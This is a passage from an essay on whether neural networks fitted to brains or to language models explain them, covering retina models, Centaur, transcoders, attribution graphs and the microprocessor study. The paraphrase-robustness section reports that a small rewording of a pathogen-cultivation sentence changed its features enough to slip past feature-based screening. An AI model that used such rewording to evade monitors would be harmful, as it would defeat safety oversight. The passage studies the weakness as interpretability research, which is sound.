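Here n is the fraction of the synapse's transmitter supply that is available, k_rec sets how fast the supply recovers, and βk_rel p(V) sets how fast the amacrine cell uses it up at voltage V. Flashes in quick succession run the supply down, so little inhibition is left to delay the burst. When the flashes are further apart, the synapse has time to recover between them, and the stronger inhibition makes the burst come later.

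They chose the constants in this equation by hand to make the burst keep pace with the flashes, so the model's success at this is not evidence for it. A better test was the prediction that the timing would follow the rhythm less closely after five flashes than after twelve, because five do not give the synapse time to settle. In the model, the delay per extra millisecond between flashes fell from about 1.15 to about 0.65 milliseconds. In the mouse retina it also fell, but by less, from 0.84 to 0.69.

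Tanaka and colleagues may still be right about salamanders. In an earlier experiment, blocking amacrine cells did not abolish the response, but the researchers did not check whether its timing still followed the rhythm. The crucial part of the new account has not been tested directly either, because no available method removes a synapse's tendency to weaken without changing its strength. Ebert and colleagues suspect that each of Tanaka's ON types combines properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. A review of amacrine cells, *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, adopts the inhibitory account but notes that the particular cells remain unidentified. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* still lists the omitted stimulus response among the things that dissecting the network has helped to explain.

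The reduction could not have produced Ebert's mechanism because the network's connections keep the same weights however often they are used, so no part of it could correspond to a synapse that weakens with repeated use. Reducing a network can only find mechanisms that its architecture allows. Even so, Tanaka and colleagues turned an unreadable network into a claim specific enough for a drug experiment to count against it. If the substitution objection is that nobody will understand the second system, it fails for these small circuits.

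### When a network is a mechanistic model of a brain

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some neural networks are good mechanistic models of brains. Their two conditions, which they call 3M++, build on an existing account of how models map onto mechanisms. First, researchers must choose a level of description that leaves out detail but is complete enough to run and produce a response to a stimulus. Second, they must match the model to a brain by the same principles they use to match one animal's brain to another's.

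The second condition sets a standard that is neither too strict nor too lax. Two mice do not have identical neurons in identical places. If the best way to predict a neuron in one mouse is to mix the activity of ten neurons in another, it would be unreasonable to require a single network unit to match that neuron exactly, but allowing a mixture of five thousand units would be too generous. In Maheswaranathan's study, the similarity between real cells likewise sets the standard for the network's units.

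A network could meet both conditions and still be too complicated for anyone to follow. Cao and Yamins discuss intelligibility separately, in a companion paper on how optimisation for a task can help explain why a brain system has its particular form. Their conditions determine whether a network describes a mechanism, so they do not answer the substitution objection's complaint about understanding.

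### Two networks fitted to the visual cortex of mice

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, fitted a much larger network to activity in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. With little extra training, this one predicted responses in new mice. It also predicted responses to new kinds of stimuli, such as noise patterns. It could predict the anatomical type of neurons and which ones were connected, although it had been fitted to activity rather than anatomy.

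The anatomical result suggests that the network captured something about the cortex beyond its responses. Researchers can also try thousands of stimuli on the network before choosing a few for a live mouse. But predicting which neurons are connected doesn't explain what the connections do. Explaining that would require a reduction like the one for the retina, on a far larger network.

The calcium imaging project that The Transmitter describes without naming is probably the one in *Beyond Black Boxes* by Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025). Their transformer, POYO+, works in the opposite direction from the retina network, taking the activity of neurons as input and estimating what the mouse was looking at or how fast it was running. Freeman and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder to the 64 numbers that the transformer computes just before its answer. The autoencoder spreads these numbers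 over 192 units, keeps only the most active units (20 in the best version) and reconstructs the original 64 from those.

They concentrated on recordings of mice watching stripes that drifted in one of eight directions at one of five rates. The transformer alone identified the direction correctly about 45 per cent of the time, and the rate about as often. With the autoencoder inserted, it still identified each more than 40 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time for direction and 20 per cent for rate. The autoencoder's units were also more selective than the original ones. The median original unit responded to at least 90 per cent of the 40 combinations of direction and rate, and the median autoencoder unit to 40 per cent. That is still 16 combinations, which are hard to sum up in one label.

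Freeman and colleagues found that switching units off had specific effects. When they silenced the units tuned to one direction, the transformer mostly lost the ability to identify that direction. Silencing units associated with SST cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, lowered the accuracy of recognising SST cells from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not affect recognition of another class, VIP. SST cells remained partly recognisable because some units carried information about both classes.

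All of this concerns the link between the autoencoder and the transformer, which is stronger than the link between the transformer and the mouse. Freeman and colleagues worked out what each unit represented from the transformer's confident predictions, not from the stripes shown on the screen. They intervened on the transformer but did not carry out matching interventions in mice. Because the transformer is a decoder, its units describe one way of reading activity in the cortex, which need not be a way the brain uses. They also found that units linked to VIP cells had stronger direction tuning than units linked to SST cells, but physiologists already knew this about the cells themselves. The autoencoder made the transformer easier to examine but has not yet added anything new about the mouse.

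### Centaur, a model of human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, built a foundation model of human cognition by further training a language model on people's choices in psychological experiments. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that the data covered about 60,000 participants, 160 tasks and more than 10 million trials, and that Centaur predicted choices better than every task-specific model that psychologists had built. Its predictions also extended to new participants and tasks.

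One of these tasks is the two-step task, in which participants choose between options whose chances of reward keep changing. Psychologists use the choices to infer how people learn. A *model-free* learner repeats whatever was recently rewarded, while a *model-based* learner also takes into account how one step leads to the next. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives Centaur's average error on this task as 0.51, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each choice participants made. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss between two options. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices, it produced the same mixture of model-free and model-based behaviour as human participants.

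This result can't show how Centaur produces the mixture. A psychologist's model of the same task has a term for each kind of learning, so the psychologist can say what would happen if one kind were weaker. Centaur's weights aren't labelled in this way. Pirolli concludes that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He also notes that Binz and colleagues originally called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but toned this down in the journal version.

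Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the task description in multiple-choice questions with "Please choose option A", as Neuroscience News reports in *Cognitive Illusion*. Centaur still gave the correct answers to the original questions. Liu and Ding take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that Centaur had learned patterns in the answers and did not rely on the instructions.

A person who is told to choose option A will normally do so, but Centaur's choices stayed the same when it was given that instruction, so at least in these questions they must depend on something else. The test showed this without access to the network's weights. A defender could reply that Centaur's training data contained no instructions like this one, and that a model can be useful within its range even if it fails outside it. But Centaur's builders presented it as a model of people in general.

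### Orbits that fit and laws that do not

With people, researchers can argue about what the right mechanism is. With simulated planets they know it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, measured how far their orbit-predicting transformer was from the law behind its data. On new solar systems its predicted positions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. After further training on the force between a planet and its sun, it should have followed Newton's law,

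$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is now the gravitational constant. To see what law the predicted forces followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For five different samples of solar systems it found five different formulas. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When they gave a comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law for every sample.

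Symbolic regression returns a formula for any numbers, so there is no reason to think that the transformer contains these five laws. They show only that its predicted forces do not follow one simple law. A second test supports this conclusion without formulas. Vafa and colleagues briefly trained the transformer on each of 100 new tasks, in which the right answer depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If it relied on these quantities, it should have given similar answers for similar solar systems, but it often gave different answers for nearly identical systems and similar answers for very different ones.

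Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves proposed a legal next move about nine times in ten. When Vafa and colleagues then trained them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all their original training had tested.

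*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the orbit study, calls the reason for the transformer's failure unclear. The size of the training set alone does not seem to explain it, since the transformer had 20 billion items of data. In a 2023 study that Vafa and colleagues point to, Lemos and colleagues were able to recover the law of gravity from a network fitted to orbits because they had already built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture.

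### Networks small enough to read

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) limited the network's size instead, fitting recurrent networks of one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people learning which options brought rewards. These networks often predicted the choices better than psychologists' standard models, and about as well as much larger networks.

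A network with one unit can be readable because it carries only a single number from each trial to the next. Suppose an animal has two options, each of which either gives a reward or does not. Only four things can happen on a trial, so four curves describe the network completely, each showing how the number changes after one kind of trial. If the number stands for how strongly the animal prefers the left option, a reader can look up whether a reward on the left has less effect when that preference is already strong. Nobody can look this up in Centaur, though it may contain the same information.

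So a close fit does not always require a complicated model, which counts against the second premise of the substitution objection. A simple model worked here because the behaviour was simple enough for a few numbers to summarise everything relevant about the past. Natural vision is probably too complex for that. The curves also describe a rule for choosing but do not show which neurons carry it out.

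### Settling for prediction and control

Some modellers deliberately give up an accurate account of the mechanism so that they can learn how certain parts of a system would respond to a change. MacLeod and Nersessian (2015), in *Modeling systems-level dynamics*, found this in two laboratories of systems biologists, who model large networks of interacting molecules. To make these networks manageable, the biologists used abstract formulas for the interactions and fitted them to data. MacLeod and Nersessian regard the resulting knowledge of how parts would respond as a limited, practical kind of understanding.

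These biologists gain mainly two of the abilities that Crook and Kästner list, prediction and control. That may be enough for someone who wants cells to produce more of a chemical. Relying on the model becomes risky when she intervenes in a way that the data did not cover, because formulas that fit the old data equally well can then give different answers. Serre and Pavlick (2025) argue in *From Prediction to Understanding* that accurate prediction by foundation models in brain science is not yet scientific understanding, and that researchers still have to connect a network's computations with the mechanisms behind neural activity and thought.

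### Why a good fit leaves the mechanism open

The underlying problem, as McCormick (2026) states in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models*, is that many mechanisms could usually have produced the same data. A question about the mechanism is settled only if its answer is the same under every mechanism that fits both the data and the researchers' stated assumptions. His example is the old theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up often improved health, so more observations of the same kind could not have refuted the theory. Evidence that separated the smells from the microbes settled the question.

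In the retina studies, Tanaka's excitatory circuit and Ebert's inhibitory one both make the burst follow the rhythm of the flashes. Recording more bursts would not have distinguished them, but blocking inhibition with strychnine did, because the two accounts imply different results under that condition. Both accounts were simple enough for someone to notice this difference, and both referred to parts an experimenter could manipulate. Tests of Centaur and the orbit transformer also exposed failures, but without a readable account of how these models work, the failures could only show what the models did not rely on. The tiny networks do provide readable accounts, but testing those accounts on neurons would require a further hypothesis about where the brain stores the numbers.

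These cases are too few and too carefully chosen to show how often the approach works. Tanaka and colleagues picked the retina because enough was known about it to check the answers, and someone who applies the same method to a less familiar region will not be able to check them in this way. None of these studies measured whether people who worked with the fitted model could reason better about its target than people who did not. Nobody has a complete account of the retina, so nobody can count how many of the circuits that look right are wrong. Counting such errors requires a target whose workings are fully known, such as the microprocessor on which two neuroscientists once tested the methods of neuroscience.

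## Stand-in networks for language models and how well they match

Researchers can record and change every activation in a language model, a network that predicts text, but they can't interpret the model directly. Many therefore fit a second network to it and trace the steps in that stand-in. The substitution objection applies most plainly here, because the language model and its stand-in are both large trained networks.

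A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to this list in two steps. First, *attention* copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, works on each token's list separately, using units called neurons.

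### Why single neurons are hard to read

An MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no single label fits it. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons. Researchers call a neuron or a direction (a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons) a *feature* when they take it to stand for one recognisable property, such as "this text is in French".

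Suppose one number h represents two features, French text (f₁) and a mention of a dog (f₂), and that h = f₁ − f₂. If the text is French with strength 3 and there is no dog, h is 3. If there is only a dog, with the same strength, h is −3. A readout that treats positive values as French and negative values as dogs is right in both cases. If both features are present with equal strength, h is 0 and both are lost, but that seldom happens if both are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that the errors of such a readout shrink towards zero as the features get rarer. A readout that could only multiply h by a constant and add another constant would miss at least half of the variation in each feature.

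A network can save space by storing rare features on top of one another (superposition), and somebody who watches h alone will see it respond to both French and dogs. Neurons will also look mixed without superposition if the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If most features are absent at any given token, a program can look for a large set of directions of which a few at a time account for the activity. A sparse autoencoder does this for the residual stream at one layer:

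$$\mathrm{SAE}(h) = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec} \approx h, \qquad z = \phi(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc})$$

Here h is the list of numbers for one token. The table of weights W_enc turns it into a much longer list, b_enc adds a constant to each entry, and the rule φ sets negative or small entries to zero. The result, z, lists each feature's activity. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so W_dec z adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activity. Adding the constants b_dec gives the reconstruction.

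A transcoder has the same form but a different goal. It receives the input of an MLP and tries to produce the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(h) = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

The transcoder is more useful than the autoencoder for a mechanistic model, which has to include activities as well as parts. The transcoder imitates a step of the computation, while the autoencoder only describes what the network represents at one point.

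In the simplest version, training a transcoder makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the imitation, and the second is λ times the total feature activity. With λ = 0.1, a feature with activity 2 adds 0.2 to the sum, so using it lowers the sum only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the features. Researchers hope that rarely active features will be understandable, and they label the features afterwards by looking at the texts in which each one is most active or by having another language model summarise those texts.

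### Building a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build a stand-in for a whole language model. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and had two targets, a small research network with 18 layers and the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their *cross-layer transcoder* has features that read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

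$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here, x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and a^ℓ lists the activities of the features that read from it. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} holds the directions that features from layer ℓ' write into layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstructed MLP output. The reconstruction at layer 3, for example, sums contributions from features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3.

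The cross-layer design shortens the explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues had the network complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each amplifying the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. But this can also remove real steps. In the same example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then strengthen each other over several layers. If the target model does this too, the cross-layer explanation omits it.

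The stand-in is much larger than the network it is supposed to explain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder as

$$N = \frac{e d^2}{2}(L^2 + 3L)$$

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each token's list, and e is the number of features per layer divided by d. With 18 layers and e = 32, this comes to about 6,050 d². An ordinary transformer has roughly 12 d² weights per layer, or 216 d² in total, so the stand-in would be 28 times its size. Any gain in intelligibility must therefore come from sparsity. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer network had 10 million features, but on average only 88 were active at each token. It missed about 11.5 per cent of the MLP activity, by a normalised measure of error. For Haiku, with 30 million features and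 235 active at each token, the error was 21.7 per cent.

The *replacement model* is the target network with the reconstructions in place of all its MLPs and its attention unchanged. For the 18-layer network, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the target's on 50 per cent of prompts. The prompts were random pieces of text on which the target was right but less than 80 per cent confident, a filter meant to exclude easy cases. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes those cases. However, the filter also excluded every prompt on which the target was wrong, and someone who wants to know why a network makes mistakes would care most about those.

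Errors accumulate in the full replacement model because each layer works on the imperfect output of earlier layers. Barez and colleagues add that agreement on the top token is only one possible measure of how well the models match, and that nobody has adequately tested the match on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Tracing a single answer

A stand-in that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the target's answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version:

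1. They run the target on the prompt and record its activity.
2. They put the cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs.
3. They freeze attention, so that information moves between tokens exactly as it did in the recording. They also freeze the factors by which the network rescales its activity.
4. At every layer and token, they add an *error term*, the difference between the recorded MLP output and the reconstruction.
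5. They draw the influences between features as an *attribution graph*.
6. They prune the graph, removing nodes and arrows that contribute little to the answer.

After the fourth step, the stand-in matches the target exactly on this prompt. It would match even if the transcoder were very inaccurate, so the match is no evidence that the two work alike. For example, suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 7. An error term of 3 makes up the difference. If an experimenter then changes something earlier in the network, so that the MLP outputs 14 and the transcoder outputs 9, the error term stays at 3 and the stand-in gives 12 instead of 14.

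Freezing makes the influences easy to calculate. The arrow from a source feature s to a later feature t has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activity of s and w_{s→t} is the combined weight of all direct routes between the two. A feature with activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. All the arrows into a feature add up to its activity before the threshold, so a reader can see exactly where that activity came from within the stand-in. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible answers and the error terms. No arrows lead into an error term, because nothing in the stand-in explains it.

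Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is now the table of these shares, the influence of one node on another along all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths of two arrows, A³ paths of three, and so on. If a token supplies 0.6 of a feature's input, and the feature supplies 0.5 of the answer's input, that path counts for 0.3. Pruning keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer. It typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but about one arrow in 500.

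In one example, the smaller model related to Haiku completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from Digital, Analytics and Group. On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote the whole of "DAG". Reversing the direction of the features for one word weakened the features for its letter, as expected from the graph.

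Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a less familiar method. One set of features estimates the rough size of the result, another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. The separation between rough size and last digit seems well supported, but the explanation of the particular wrong answers is not.

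### What the graphs leave out

Because the method freezes attention, it can't explain why attention moved the information it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens after the letter B, but it didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as the correct answer. They found by other means that three features for correct answers contribute, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. They call the graphs essentially useless for prompts like this one.

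Error terms can also hide the part of a computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find out why Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace the cause any further. Safety researchers would especially like to understand such prompts, but a transcoder fitted to ordinary text is likely to do badly on them.

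The graphs also show only active features, but a feature may matter because something has switched it off. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and known names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

The labels given to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers and see exactly what each feature responds to. They found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". Nobody can list all possible refusals or mentions of danger in the same way, so labels in those areas are probably even less reliable.

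A label may also be right about most cases but not all. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S, which may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during", many features seemed to promote that word, but none was active on all twelve prompts, so they grouped related features by hand.

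A good label also doesn't show that the target model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, including tests of how readable the features are. Another check is to retrain the autoencoder and see which features reappear. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half do. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones tend not to.

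### Making the same change in the target and the stand-in

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in the target model in turn and measuring how much later features changed. They ranked pairs of features by this effect and by their influence in the graph, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

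The test is easier to pass than it may seem. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from how the arrows were calculated, so only the later, indirect effects can provide real evidence against a graph. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features together, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero before the answer changed. They call this degree of validation very coarse.

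They also made the same changes in the target and in the corrected stand-in and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The sizes of the effects matched less well, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reproduced the target's outputs more often, but on this test their intermediate steps matched the target's no better and, if anything, slightly worse.

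Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training text might still have learned a different function from the one it imitates, which would show only on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues had already warned that a simplified model can match a network on familiar data and fail elsewhere.

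### Paraphrases and certified bounds

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They used published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of small language models and compared the 20 most active features before and after. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym from a dictionary database. A medium one replaced every content word before the point of interest, and for a major one a language model rewrote the sentence. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index,

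$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 have 14 features in common, the index is 14/26, or 0.54. Averaged over layers, some of the results were:

| Target | Fitted network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
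| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Neither kind of network is consistently more stable. An index of 0.13 means that only four or five of the 20 features remain. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, a small rewording changed the main features of a sentence about cultivating a pathogen to features about workplace culture. Anyone screening requests by their features would have let the reworded version through.

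These changes may not come from errors in the fitted network. The target itself predicts a different next token after 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should change when the target's processing does. A synonym can also change the meaning of the text. Stability alone has little value, because a stand-in whose features never changed would score a perfect 1 but show nothing about the target.

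Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness directly. For a transcoder, they looked for a number δ such that

$$\max_i \left| \mathrm{MLP}(h)_i - \mathrm{TC}(h)_i \right| \le \delta$$

for every h in a region around the recorded activity, where i runs over the entries of the output. The region includes the activity that the synonyms produce and everything in between. Searching for bad cases shows how large δ must be at least, and a program that reasons about the whole region at once certifies an upper limit. A certified limit covers inputs that nobody has tried, which no set of experiments can do.

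Ladner and Althoff found substantial gaps at every layer of GPT-2. In the first layer, they could certify that the sparse autoencoder's error stays below 1, but rewording shifts the target's own activity by about as much. The gaps were larger in later layers and generally larger for transcoders, which have the harder task. Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features in these later layers still allow a meaningful interpretation.

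Ladner and Althoff then retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder with the certified limit as part of its training objective. The limit fell by about 90 per cent, and the autoencoder used fewer features. But only two or three of the 20 main features were certain to survive rewording, which they attribute mainly to GPT-2 not being very robust. The certificates also cover only one layer at a time, because the method can't yet follow a region of inputs through a whole language model.

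### Using the original neurons instead

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat the target's own neurons on every measure they tried. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the comparison, keeping only the most active neurons at each token, around 50, and setting the rest to zero. This alone worked badly on Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. They then added a single fitted linear map, a table of weights that corrects the combined output of the remaining neurons.

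To compare the outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose usual form is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where p_i is the probability that the target gives to token i and q_i the probability that the stand-in gives to it. It is zero only if all the probabilities agree, so it picks up differences that a comparison of top predictions misses. Suppose that the target gives two tokens 0.65 and 0.35. A stand-in that gives them 0.55 and 0.45 has the same top prediction but a divergence of about 0.02.

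With the linear map, the pruned neurons matched the target's outputs more closely than transcoders did, and the same was true in other language models. But the neurons reconstructed the MLP's activity much less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the target's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was fitted partly to the outputs, whereas transcoders are normally trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. Still, it is surprising that a correction as small as one linear map was enough.

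They also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of neurons. In 13 published transcoders, these copies made up around half of the active features in late layers, but far fewer in early ones. They reliably reappeared across training runs. The other features varied more between runs and matched less well how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

This weakens the case for fitting a stand-in, at least in late layers. Neurons are already part of the target, so they leave less link uncertainty. But they are still hard to read. At their strongest activations they are about as specific as transcoder features, but at weaker ones they mix several topics. They also miss fine distinctions. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in about 76 per cent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none, so someone who wants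 to know about particular phrases may still prefer the transcoder. Attribution graphs built from neurons attributed more of the answer to error terms than graphs from one widely used set of transcoders, though not more than graphs from another type.

### Taking the target's own weights apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid imitating the MLPs and divide up the weights themselves. They write each of the target's weight tables W as a sum of very simple tables:

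$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

U_c and V_c are lists of numbers, and Δ is the difference between W and the sum. When W acts on an input x, subcomponent c adds U_c to the output, scaled by how far x points in the direction V_c. If x has no part in that direction, the subcomponent adds nothing. W can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The pieces and Δ add up exactly to the target's weights, W. Many other sets of pieces do too, just as Alice could rewrite her model of five factors without changing its outputs, so the exact sum doesn't show that these pieces are real parts. To choose between sets, Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which as few pieces as possible are necessary on any given input, and the network gives the same output when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is fully or partly removed.

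Trying every combination of removals is infeasible, so training searches for the most damaging ones and adjusts the pieces until even those do little harm. This is a stricter test than switching off all the supposedly irrelevant pieces at once, which can succeed because two errors cancel. Each piece should also be as simple as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The pieces it found were about as readable as transcoder features and less prone to splitting one feature into several narrow ones. The method also works on attention, which Ameisen and colleagues had to freeze. Some of the pieces it finds there span several *heads*, the units into which engineers divide attention. As a demonstration, Bushnaq and colleagues used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the part of the network that predicts emotions.

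The substitution objection applies less to an explanation in terms of the target's weights, since no separate system has to match the target. But a training procedure still determines the pieces, and people still have to work out what each one is for and how they interact. The method also assumes that a network has parts that do different things on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy examples. Their target has 67 million weights, far fewer than the networks behind chatbots.

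### Training a network that is easier to read

Gao and colleagues (2025) took another approach and trained transformers in which most weights are zero. According to Barez and colleagues, the method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, and keeps fewer as training continues. In the sparsest networks, less than 1 per cent of the weights remain. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others, so the group of connections that performs a task is much smaller than in an ordinary transformer.

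To check such a group, the researchers replace the activity of the other parts with its average. The group is sufficient if the network still performs the task, and necessary if removing the group makes the network fail. The groups passed both tests. The researchers identify the mechanism directly in the original network, without a transcoder or error terms.

A sparse network is weaker than a dense one of the same size, and training it takes much more computing power. Larger sparse networks can recover some of the lost capability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. People still have to interpret the small groups, and a group found for one task does not explain the rest of the network.

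An explanation of a sparse network also applies only to that network. Someone who wants to understand a chatbot already in use can't assume that it solves a task the same way as a sparse network trained separately. She would have to show that the two work alike before applying the explanation to the chatbot, and the sparse network would then be one more stand-in that needs testing.

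## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

A researcher can check how often a method of explanation goes wrong by testing it on systems that people already understand. She applies the method as though she knew nothing about the system, then compares the result with the right answer. If they differ, the method can produce a convincing story about a mechanism that isn't there. She can also try the method on a network that has learned nothing, where it should find very little.

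### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced 3,510 of its transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the connections between them, and written a simulator that could run old video games. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, and treated the three games as behaviours of an animal.

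Any student of electrical engineering can explain how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends the contents of two small stores, called registers, to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead towards this description.

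To imitate brain lesions, the researchers jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. The transistors that only one game needed do general jobs, such as adding binary digits. Presumably that game happened to need a particular adder while it was starting up and the others did not. Someone who applied the usual reasoning about brain damage might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors are dedicated to Donkey Kong.

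The other methods also gave results much like those from brains:

- Some transistors switched at a rate that depended on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as though they were tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they plotted had no direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in a region showed rhythms like brain waves. Their frequencies were by-products of the computation.
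- Sorting the transistors by their connections produced several "cell types", some of which matched real jobs such as storing a state. Physically, the chip has only one type of transistor.
- Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where results are stored. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.
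- Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory.

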